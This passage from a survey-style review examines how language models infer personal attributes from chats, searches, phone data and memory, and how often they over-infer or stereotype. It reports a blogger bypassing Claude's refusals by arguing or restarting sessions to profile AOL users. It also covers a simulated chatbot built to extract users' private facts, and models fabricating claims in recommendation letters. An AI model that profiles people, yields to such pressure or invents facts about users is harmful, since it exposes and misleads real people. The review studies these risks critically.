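A model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, but the pattern of errors fits these associations well. Some of the associations would be sensible in the right population. Only 6% of this group were 45 or over, so guessing that bracket would seldom be correct. But the prompt didn't include the group's make-up, so the model's assumptions about it must have come from its training.

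The paper overstates one of these errors. It says at one point that the model took about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, but those are the shares that the model got wrong in any way, about 140 people in all. The model named the United States or Britain only 113 times across the whole group, and its scores imply that it wrongly placed around 60 people in India, many of them presumably Pakistanis.

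Before removing anything, Zaman and Garimella used the same model to count personal information in all 1.24 million messages that the donors had sent. The model found some in 34.5% of them. About a quarter of these messages concerned work or education, and fewer than 2% stated an age or gender. The count is probably too high, because the prompt for sorting the messages included an instruction to assume that people were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. For example, if someone asked about a neighbour's rash without mentioning the neighbour, the model would count the rash as the user's own.

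### Conversations with an assistant that remembers

In a chat log, unlike a list of purchases, the assistant writes part of the record, and its replies affect what the user says next. Staab and colleagues simulated a malicious chatbot that steered friendly conversations towards a user's age, sex and home town. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot guessed these facts correctly 59% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

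Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, asked whether something similar happens with an ordinary assistant that has no such aim but remembers earlier conversations. They created 300 simulated users, each with 24 attributes copied from one respondent to a US census survey, ranging from age and occupation to health insurance and number of vehicles. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who each brought 80 everyday requests to an assistant. Four models took turns as the assistant, which summarized each conversation after it ended. The assistant wrote these summaries in both versions of the experiment but could read earlier ones during conversations in only one version. At the end, the model inferred all 24 attributes from the full set of summaries.

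On average, the models inferred 59.3% of the attributes correctly when the assistant had used its memory, and 53.3% when it had not. (The score gives less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.) Neither number is a reliable estimate for real people. The model playing a user is given the list of attributes, and another prompt produces requests to suit them, so the conversations may contain more clues than usual. The six-point difference is more informative, because the users and their requests were the same in both versions.

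The extra information came from users' reactions to what the assistant remembered. Suppose a user mentions changing shifts at work. If the assistant later suggests a meal plan that fits around night shifts, the user might accept it and add which nights they work. The new summary is then more definite about the user's schedule than the old one. With memory, the assistant mentioned something it knew about the user only from an earlier conversation in 38% of its replies. After the opening message, users stated an attribute outright in 18.5% of their messages with memory, compared with 12.1% without it. In the first conversation, when there was nothing to remember, the two versions hardly differed.

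Errors about the user can persist in the same way. About 3% of the replies carried one forward. Users corrected 31% of these errors, but 45% went into the next summary uncorrected, and a third reappeared when the model next inferred the user's attributes.

Refusing to discuss a subject did not reliably protect the simulated users either. In some runs they were told not to state any of their attributes, and those without health insurance refused to talk about insurance more often than those who had it (21% of the time, compared with 7%). After a refusal, the model's next inference was right for 41% of the uninsured users, compared with 27% when they had not refused. For insured users, it was right 71% of the time after a refusal and 90% otherwise. The model seems to have treated refusal as a sign of having no insurance, which exposed some uninsured users and mislabelled some insured ones.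 But Claude decided when the simulated users refused, and real people may be reticent about different things.

The models could answer "undetermined" for any attribute, but with memory they did so only about 4% of the time, and about 38% of their other answers were wrong. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, got 66% and 65% of the attributes right from the same summaries. Unlike the original four, they could reason at length before answering, which may explain some of the improvement.

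Kaneko and colleagues also ran a small trial with eight real people, who each held 30 conversations about their own lives and were told not to state any of eight attributes. By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. For seven of the participants, these included at least one attribute that they did not remember stating. The assistant's memory was on for half of the conversations, and for all eight people the model made more of its first correct inferences during that half. These results suggest that the effect is real, but eight people are too few to measure its size.

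### Search histories

Search engines have held detailed records of people's interests for much longer than chatbots have. In the study by Zaman and Garimella, 212 of the Indian participants also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories, and answered further questions about themselves. The same Llama model inferred six attributes from each kind of record. The table gives F1 scores, weighted so that larger groups count for more.

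| Kind of record | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The scores for gender are high largely because the group contained 174 men and 38 women. Answering "man" every time would have scored 0.74. The model correctly identified 61% of the women from Google searches, the best source for gender. The group's make-up may also have raised the scores for religion. If about 80% of the group were Hindu, as in India as a whole, answering "Hindu" for everyone would have scored about 0.71, which is what the model achieved from the ChatGPT logs. It scored higher with YouTube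 searches because people look up prayers and rituals there by name. The model did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four kinds of record.

No single source was best for everything, and with 212 people, differences of a few hundredths mean little. The larger gaps make sense. ChatGPT users describe their studies and work in full sentences, which makes their education easier to infer. Income is hard to infer from searches because people don't only look up things they can afford. Zaman and Garimella found that the model put students in high income brackets when they searched for expensive goods or advanced qualifications, and put well-paid people in middle brackets because most of their searches were about everyday things.

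Llama was choosing from short lists of answers, but a newer model can turn a search history into a biography of several pages. One blogger showed this with records that AOL, an American internet company, released in 2006. They contain some 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and copies still circulate. The blogger selected users with many searches and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to read the logs of five to ten users at a time and summarise each person. About a thousand searches were enough for a profile that covered location, age, health, faith and marriage, with quotations from the log as evidence. This took no special software. Claude sometimes refused, and the blogger then either argued with it or started a new session.

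Claude marked many of its findings as "high" or "very high" confidence, but it tended to treat all the searches on an account as one person's. The blogger blamed this largely on the wording of the task. Treating the searches this way is probably even riskier with records from 2006 than with today's shared shopping accounts, because families then often used one computer. The resulting profile may mix details from several people.

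Readers of the exercise objected that nobody had verified the conclusions. The blogger had checked the quotations against the logs and found them genuine, but nobody had asked the people concerned whether the conclusions were right. One reader pointed out that a story can make sense and still be wrong. Another thought that Claude had relied on a stereotype when it inferred an inner conflict from two sets of searches that a contented person could easily have made. Claude had also very probably seen the AOL logs in training, although it recognised only the most famous users. The exercise is good evidence that such profiles are now easy to make, but it provides no estimate of how often they are right.

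### Phone data

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* reports a larger study in which the people described judged the results themselves. The researchers built a system, PRIVA-SEE, to imitate what an advertising company could do with the permissions people routinely give apps. They recruited 465 American adults through Prolific and paid each $15 to install it.

The app collected up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favoured screenshots, favourites, pictures taken far from home and pictures in folders with names such as "private" or "secret". Zaman and Garimella used Llama-3.3-70B to read the text and a related model to read the photos, and instructed both to infer sensitive things such as politics, relationships, diagnoses and habits. Another step then picked the five inferences that seemed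 most sensitive, specific and likely to be accurate. The process took less than three minutes on average, after which the participants rated the five statements.

About a quarter of the statements concerned location, 17.4% money, 11.3% relationships, 8.5% medical conditions and 4.5% religion. A handful were about reproductive health, including plans for a pregnancy. Participants rated 48.8% of the statements accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 3.6% neither accurate nor inaccurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. They thus rated nearly a third inaccurate to some degree, even though the system had chosen the statements partly for their likely accuracy. Participants were more often comfortable with the accurate statements.

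Some of the accurate statements required almost no inference. From a photo of an insurance card, the system reported that the participant had a policy and gave its number. Accuracy was highest when the model's explanation cited telephone area codes (62.3%) or the calendar (59.3%), where people record their plans. In contrast, the system told one participant that they belonged to a particular church because many of its members lived nearby. The participant rated this accurate, but the evidence only made membership more likely, and a neighbour of another faith would have received the same statement.

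### How far to trust the accuracy figure

Also, 23.9% of the statements were about the user "or someone close to them", which made them easier to get right. Suppose that 5% of people have a certain illness and that a participant has nine close friends and relatives. If each person's chance of being ill is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of the ten has the illness is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for the participant alone. A participant who doesn't have the illness may therefore honestly rate the statement accurate.

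The paper doesn't report separate ratings for these statements, but a rough calculation limits how much they could have affected the results. Even if participants had rated all of them accurate, about 33% of the remaining statements would still have been accurate. If participants had rated 60% of them accurate, which seems more realistic, about 45% of the rest would have been accurate. The loose wording probably raises the system's measured accuracy by a few percentage points but doesn't explain its success.

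The ratings also don't measure what the system missed, since participants saw only the five statements it had selected. A company that needed to know one particular thing about every customer, such as whether they had children, could not pick the easiest cases in this way.

To find out why statements were wrong, the researchers sorted participants' comments into 14 types of error. The shares below cover errors in the models' explanations as well as in the statements. They add up to more than 100%, evidently because some comments fell under several types.

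| Group in the paper | Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate-adjacent | Wrong date or time | 18.7% |
| | True of another person | 11.9% |
| | Feeling or interest overstated | 6.4% |
| | Wrong relationship between two people | 4.5% |
| | Closeness to someone overstated | 3.5% |
| | Quantity or frequency overstated | 3.0% |
| Incorrect assumption | Wrong income | 33.3% |
| | Wrong age, race, gender or similar | 8.6% |
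| | Community's traits applied to the person | 4.9% |
| | Tenant taken for a home owner | 4.3% |
| | Current location taken for home | 3.4% |
| Incorrect inference | Based on a false fact | 10.3% |
| | Acronym, title or similar misread | 4.5% |
| | Too vague to be accurate | 2.5% |

Income accounted for a third of the errors, often because the model inferred that someone in a prosperous area was prosperous too. The choice of participants made this worse. According to the paper, 28.7% of them earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans, so a guess based on the area's average would often have been too high. The same method might seem more accurate in a richer sample, even though the evidence for its guesses would be no stronger.

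The researchers call the first group "accurate-adjacent" because an advertiser could still profit from such statements. A company selling riding lessons may not care whether the person in a photo with a horse is the phone's owner or a relative. If a calendar contains a sick parent's appointments, a statement that the phone's owner is ill is close to accurate only for an advertiser's purposes, and the error can be serious for the owner. The contacts and calendars also exposed friends and relatives who had never installed the app, and 9.6% of the statements concerned a family member or a relationship.

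The paper describes its accuracy figures as lower bounds on what a large company could achieve. This is plausible, because the two models date from 2024 and were well behind the best of 2026, the system was given only ten photos from each phone, and the researchers had a small cluster of processors. When Kaneko and colleagues gave the same summaries to stronger models, accuracy rose by about six points. But a stronger model cannot determine an individual's salary from the neighbourhood average. At best, it can make a more cautious claim from that evidence. More data could supply the missing fact, or it could create more opportunities for error, as the income estimates of Breckenridge and colleagues suggest.

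The paper's benchmark is a 2019 study by Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield, in which major data brokers were right about gender and age bracket 24.4% of the time on average. PRIVA-SEE's 48.8% is twice as high, and the PRIVA-SEE researchers conclude that its inferences are often more accurate and more specific than those of the existing advertising trade, but the two numbers measure different tasks. The brokers had to answer a fixed question about each person, while PRIVA-SEE's claims had no fixed topic and could include a participant's friends and family. The two studies also used different people and scoring methods, and participants judging statements about themselves may be more lenient than a check against a known age and gender.

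The ChatGPT histories allow a somewhat closer comparison. Llama got gender right for 76% of those users and age bracket for 52%. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it got both right for about 40%, which is also well above the brokers' figure if that figure means getting both right. But two thirds of those users were men and 40% were between 25 and 34. If age and gender were unrelated in the group, always guessing "man aged 25 to 34" would have been right about 26% of the time.

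## Controlled tests of claims that go beyond the evidence

When a participant in the phone study rated a statement accurate, the statement may have been a lucky guess. MirageBench, a test by Sun and colleagues, counts unsupported claims even when they are true.

### How MirageBench works

MirageBench has 150 invented people, or personas. The researchers wrote eight of them, took 70 from an existing dataset and had a language model generate the other 72. Each persona has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation, but the model being tested receives only three facts, in the persona's own words. These usually reveal an occupation and one or two hobbies. Fifty personas fit a common stereotype (a female nurse who enjoys yoga), fifty defy one (a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting), and fifty do neither.

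Twelve models from seven families completed six writing tasks for each persona: a dating profile, a weekend itinerary for an unfamiliar city, a letter of recommendation, a suggestion for a $100 birthday gift, a description of the persona's home, and an account of what stresses the persona most. Their instructions were to be "specific and personalized". The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was not one of the twelve. It split each text into separate claims about the persona and sorted the claims into four categories. There were 143,616 claims in all, about 13 per text.

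One persona, Alex, is a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, had an amazing time rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee this morning. Of the four claims below, the one about Seattle is an invented example and the other three come from the paper.

| Claim about Alex | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys rock climbing | Grounded | Restates what Alex said |
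| Lives in or near Seattle | Reasonable | One common-sense step from working there |
| Has a home with "a modern and functional design" | Stereotype | Rests on an idea of how software engineers live |
| Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Fabricated | Alex said nothing about wanting to meet anyone |

Stereotype and fabricated claims together make up over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

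A text that made only these four claims would have a rate of 50%. The judge also marked each claim as correct or incorrect against the full profile, but the paper doesn't report those results. The rate doesn't measure overconfidence. Sun and colleagues give "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" as an example of a stereotype, so a claim seems to count as a stereotype even when it is hedged with "probably".

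### Rates by model and task

Every model over-inferred in more than a third of its claims. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (35.1%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (35.4%), and highest for Qwen3-8B, a small open model (48.7%). The mean was 41.6%. On average, 25.9% of a model's claims were grounded, 32.5% reasonable, 10.5% stereotypes and 31.1% fabricated.

Newer models have beaten the best of these, but more capable models did not reliably have lower rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower rate than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (41.1%), but GPT-5.5 (38.5%) had a slightly higher rate than the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano (37.6%).

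The task made more difference than the model, as the table shows. The percentages are shares of all claims made in that task.

| Task | Claims per text | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 17.4 | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 14.9 | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 11.2 | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
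| Weekend itinerary | 14.4 | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 11.1 | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 10.8 | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro went beyond the evidence in 52.5% of its claims about homes, while Qwen3-8B did so in only 34.2% of its claims when choosing a gift. A typical description of a home contained about ten unsupported claims.

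This result is the most relevant to living arrangements, because a description of someone's home can easily suggest who else lives there. But the paper doesn't sort the claims by subject. The 57.8% includes claims about lamps and houseplants as well as any about flatmates or spouses, so it doesn't show how often a model invented a partner.

### Requests that call for invention

Some of the over-inference measured in MirageBench is just compliance with the request. The prompt, "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", was a request to make up details about a home the model had never seen. A model that answered only from the three facts would have had almost nothing to write.

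The judge was instructed to count any claim without support in the three facts as over-inference, even if the task seems to require it. Under this rule, an itinerary that describes the user as planning a weekend trip contains a fabrication, although the user has just asked for a weekend itinerary. So does a dating profile that says Alex wants to meet someone, although Alex requested the profile. Sun and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an assistant cannot directly know what a user intends, but they accept that it makes the over-inference rates for such tasks upper bounds. The rule seems too strict for the dating profile, because the request is good evidence that the user wants to meet someone.

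Leaving out the home and letter tasks, which demand the most invention, lowers the overall rate from 41.8% of all claims to about 34%. The request implied some of the remaining claims, so a fairer figure would be lower still. The gift task is probably the best guide to what models do when they don't need to invent anything, since a chalk bag is a sensible present for a climber. More than a quarter of the claims in that task still had no support.

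Invention can be harmful even when a user has invited it. The person who asks about the flat knows the model is guessing, but an employer who receives a letter of recommendation doesn't. Sun and colleagues quote letters that praise someone who "mentored junior colleagues", a claim with no basis in the three facts.

MirageBench's instructions never allowed a model to leave gaps or ask a question first, so the effect of the task remains unmeasured. The nearest comparison is a direct request to list what the three facts imply, which produced far fewer bad answers. It would also help to vary the number of facts, because an assistant with months of conversations to draw on has many more than three. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nearly half of what a personalised model "knows" about its user is something the user never communicated.

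### Why models fill the gaps

Sun and colleagues offer three explanations, though they did not run separate experiments to test them. One is length, because three facts support only a few grounded claims and a model that keeps writing has to go beyond them. This fits the figures for the six tasks well, since the average text contained only about two to four grounded claims on every task, while the total number of claims ranged from 11 to 17.

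Length explains the differences between models less well. Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between text length and over-inference rate. But they calculated it from the models' audits of their own claims, which proved a misleading way to compare models. Based on the judge's labels, the correlation between number of claims and over-inference rate across the 12 models is only about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini made fewer claims than most of the models and still had a rate of 45.1%.

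Models also fill gaps with what is common in the population. Stereotypes are most frequent, at 19.8% of claims, in the task where a model has to describe someone's home and the only clue is their job. A guess based on a group can be reasonable. If most software engineers in Seattle rented flats, "you probably rent" would be a fair statement of the odds. But a model goes beyond the evidence when it writes about a particular engineer's furniture as though someone had described it.

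The last explanation is that the genre invites unsupported claims. A letter of recommendation has to mention achievements, and the prompt added "Make it convincing." The resulting claims were far more often fabrications (40.4%) than stereotypes (7.8%), which suggests that the models relied more on the conventions of such letters than on any impression of the user. If so, understanding the user better would not help much, and the model should instead ask for the missing achievements or leave a blank.

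### How far to trust the judge

All these rates depend on labels from one judge model. To check those labels, an annotator labelled 400 of the claims, 100 from each of the judge's categories, without seeing the judge's answers. The annotator and the judge chose the same category for 89.8% of the claims, and for 95.0% they agreed on whether the claim was over-inference. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.863 for the four categories and 0.900 for over-inference alone.

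The judge was slightly lenient by the annotator's standard. The annotator found over-inference in 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable, but found only six acceptable inferences among the 200 that the judge had called stereotypes or fabrications. If these proportions held across the full set of claims, about a third of which the judge had called reasonable, the annotator would have put the overall rate at about 46% instead of 42%.

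The judge could also see the persona's full profile, which might have made a true guess look better supported than it was. The annotator could not see the profile and still mostly agreed with the judge, so this probably had little effect.

A more serious problem is that only one person annotated the claims, using the same definitions as the judge. High agreement shows that the judge applied those definitions consistently, but other people might disagree about which claims go beyond the evidence. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three people assessed 1,983 attributes that a model had extracted from the chats of 77 users, 47 of them real. They could accept each attribute, reject it or mark it uncertain, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.314). The task was different and perhaps harder, but the result suggests that people often disagree about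 how much a conversation reveals.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models can look better than they are when tested on invented users. The share of attributes that annotators rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The most common reason for doubt, in 53.9% of cases, was that the model had inferred a lasting trait from a single event, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as attributing to the user the five years of marketing experience described in a fictional cover letter.

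Finally, a judge may favour models made by the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models to judge pairs of answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a similar tendency in Claude and GPT judges. These studies measured preferences for answers, not labels of over-inference, so their figures can't be used to correct MirageBench directly. But there is some doubt about Claude Opus 4.6's second place, because the judge was also a Claude model. Correcting for any such bias would hardly change the mean, because only one of the 12 models was a Claude.

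### Stereotypes as evidence

Over-inference was less common for personas who defied a stereotype (37.0%) than for those who fitted one (44.8%), and the gap appeared in all 12 models. Stereotype claims accounted for about two thirds of the gap and fabrications for the rest. Neutral personas had almost the same rate as stereotypical ones (43.9%), so the unusual personas seem to have lowered the rate, perhaps because a model that has just read about a kindergarten teacher's 500-pound deadlift is less ready to assume he fits the stereotype in other ways. These personas' facts may also have revealed more. For example, the same teacher mentions knitting a scarf for his girlfriend, which settles his relationship status. A lower rate of unsupported claims doesn't mean fewer false ones, since a stereotyped guess about someone who defies the stereotype is more likely to be wrong.

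*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) isolated the effect of stereotypes in 14,000 conversations built from templates. The simulated user asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned things associated with one of 12 groups, such as miso soup (Asian) or beer (male), while others mentioned only neutral things such as bread and water. Three small open models served as the assistant.

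When asked directly about the user's race, gender, age or class, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases. But Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise which group a user had named in an introduction. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after a neutral conversation. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The assumption sometimes appeared in the text too, as when Llama was asked for a story about the user at a festival of "my culture" and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

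This sometimes happened even when users stated their identity. When a user gave their gender and then discussed things associated with another gender, the probe detected the wrong gender in Llama in up to 38.6% of cases. In Gemma's answers to requests for advice or stories, mentions of the wrong gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

A probe shows what information someone can read from a model's internal activity, but the model may not use that information. After a conversation about miso soup, for example, the activity may contain a lot of information about Asia without representing a belief about the user. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested whether five models of up to 14 billion parameters used such information when recommending films. It compared conversations that differed only in their cues to race, gender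 or age. The recommendations changed significantly in four to seven of the nine conditions, depending on the model. Cues that suggested a Black user or a child had an effect in every model, while cues that suggested a White user had none in any. Where the effect was strong, larger changes in internal activity accompanied larger changes in the recommendations, and removing the internal signal could suppress the effect, which suggests that the models were using the signal at least in those cases.

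Larger commercial models behave similarly. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 synthetic requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some users stated their race, while others only mentioned an interest or organisation associated with it, or wrote in a dialect. The researchers looked up the share of each recommended place's population that was of the user's race. Stating a race had the largest effect on this share, which may be what a user who mentions it wants. Mentioning an associated interest or organisation had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little.

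The researchers also asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. When the models answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods they had recommended were on average 11% to 18% Black, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 13% for users who gave no sign of their race. The difference is only a few percentage points, but it appeared in all seven models. Users who gave no sign of their race did not get neutral advice either, because their recommendations were close to those for White users.

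Real purchase records can show whether a stereotype is accurate. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) used Amazon histories collected by Berke and colleagues from 3,449 people who did not share their accounts. Five models guessed each customer's gender with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.70. They relied on familiar associations, such as tools and electronics with men and cosmetics with women. Many of these associations hold on average. However, all the models associated vehicle lift kits and DVD players with men, even though women in the data bought them more often.

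The effects a study finds also depend on the cues it uses. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race or gender through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The same kind of cue changed the answers in almost the same way for Black and White users (a correlation of 0.98), while different kinds of cue for the same race produced less similar changes (0.66). The models responded more to the form of the cue than to the group it was meant to suggest. A test that uses miso soup and beer as cues shows that such details matter, but it can't establish how a model treats Asian users or men in general.

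### What accumulates in memory

An unsupported claim in a single reply may do little damage if the assistant doesn't retain it. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot to see what happens when the assistant keeps notes. Each model received eight messages from a persona, one at a time, and after each one updated a file with sections for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions.

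GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. GLM-5.1 went from 16.5 to 121.5. Nine of the 12 models added attributes at a nearly steady rate, between 5 and 15 per round. GPT-5.4-nano ended with about as many as it began with (15), but it replaced about 82% of its entries each round. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed 5% or fewer.

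No model ever withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5, for example, inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

The pilot used only two personas, and its instructions told the models not to remove earlier entries "unless the new message directly contradicts them". This explains much of the growth, but not the failure to withdraw contradicted inferences, which the instructions allowed. However, the example may not be a real contradiction, because a professional in a smaller city might also visit a big one for fun for the first time. The paper doesn't report how many real contradictions the 16 messages contained, and there may have been very few.

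Larger experiments make the concern more credible. Errors also persisted from one summary to the next in Kaneko and colleagues' simulated conversations. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with three kinds of memory on 3,776 decisions and found that subtle biases grew over time and spread to unrelated subjects.

Stored information can distort later answers even when it is correct. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, with and without memory, on 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. The questions tested whether a model would bring up personal details where they didn't belong, agree with the user too readily, or give much the same reply to different questions. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Every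 form of memory worsened scores, by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same model without memory.

Those percentages overstate the damage. A model without memory has no personal details to bring up, so it scores close to 100% on the questions about irrelevant details almost automatically. A more informative test used 200 questions that referred to invented events in the user's life. On a scale where 100 means that the model always resisted the false memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without memory and between 14 and 17 with it. Having a real record made both models more likely to accept an invented event, even though it should have helped them notice that the event wasn't there.

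Hu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the memory systems, which retrieved personal details even when they were irrelevant to the question. The models then gave those details more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked human annotators and models which of a user's attributes should affect the answer to a new request. The annotators each chose about 20% of the attributes, while the models chose 40% to 60%.

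## Whether models know when they are guessing

An assistant can separate its guesses about a user from what the user said only if something in the model distinguishes the two. Here, a model "knows" it is guessing if some measurable signal, such as a stated confidence percentage, differs between its sound and unsound claims. Researchers look for that signal in several ways, which can give different results for the same model.

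### Ways of measuring confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. When it answers "yes" or "no" to whether a household is about to move, the probabilities of those two words can serve as a measure of its confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same claim. Most companies also withhold these probabilities for their best models, as Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*.

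Asking the model for a percentage is simpler. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that overconfidence grew as questions became harder. These results may not apply to word probabilities, because a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on the other, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

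Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If in nine runs out of ten it answers that a couple is separating, its confidence is taken to be 90%. But this measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates from repeated runs correlated at about 0.77 with one another, but at no more than 0.10 with what the learners did. The estimates were on average 33 percentage points too high, or 47 points when the model had more context.

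Finally, in a self-audit, a model rereads its own text and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. A label indicates whether the model judged that there was evidence for the claim, not whether it is true. Because the labels aren't probabilities, researchers can't check their calibration and can only compare them with someone else's labels.

### Expected calibration error

For claims that do carry percentages, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). With the claims sorted into bins by stated confidence, often ten of equal width, its formula is

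ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where N is the number of claims, nₖ is the number in bin k, and the other two terms are the share of claims in that bin that are true and the average confidence stated for them. Suppose a model makes 20 claims about different households, such as "they are moving" or "a grandparent lives here", and someone asks the households.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
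|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.30 | 10/20 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.00 | 5/20 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 5/20 × 0.20 = 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.20. The model is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom row, and both errors add to the ECE. Comparing only the averages (65% confidence, 55% true) would give a gap of 0.10, because the two errors partly cancel.

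Answering "55%" every time would have reduced the ECE to zero, just as giving every household the base rate does. Many studies, including *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). The Brier score here is 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering "50%" every time would have scored.

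Small samples also inflate the ECE. Even if the percentages in the table were exactly right in the long run, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.11 on 20 claims divided this way. An ECE based on a few dozen claims about a few people therefore means little.

### Listing inferences and writing for the user

In the MirageBench test, Sun and colleagues gave models three facts about an invented person. They asked each model to list every claim it could "reasonably infer" from the facts, mark each as stated or inferred, and explain its reasoning. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, depending on the model. When the same models wrote dating profiles, letters and other texts from the same facts, about 42% of their claims went beyond the evidence.

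These two figures may not measure the same thing. The judge's instructions use "incorrect" for claims that conflict with the person's full profile, and treat support from the three facts as a separate question. If the lower figure counts only conflicts with the profile, it leaves out unsupported guesses that the profile neither confirms nor contradicts. The real gap could then be smaller than the average of 38.6 percentage points that Sun and colleagues report.

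They call the gap a form of "behavioral dishonesty", arguing that models know when asked that certain inferences are unwarranted but make them freely when unmonitored. The answers to the direct question are weak evidence for this. They showed that models can make a cautious list, but the question didn't cover the claims the models went on to write, such as whether someone's job in software is evidence about their furniture. The experiment also didn't vary monitoring. It varied the request, which was for reasonable inferences in one case and for a "specific and personalized" piece of writing in the other.

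The self-audits are better evidence. After writing each text, the model was shown it again with definitions of the four categories of claim and labelled its own claims. On average, the 12 models labelled about 40% of their claims as stereotypes or fabrications, close to the judge's 42%. Most of the models could evidently recognise a good deal of their own invention when asked to look for it.

That is still not dishonesty in the ordinary sense, which involves misleading someone. A novelist can also say afterwards which parts of a book are invented. When the user asked for a guess, as with the description of a home, the difference in task probably explains most of the gap. Calling the model dishonest is more justified for the letters of recommendation, though the user had asked for a convincing letter.

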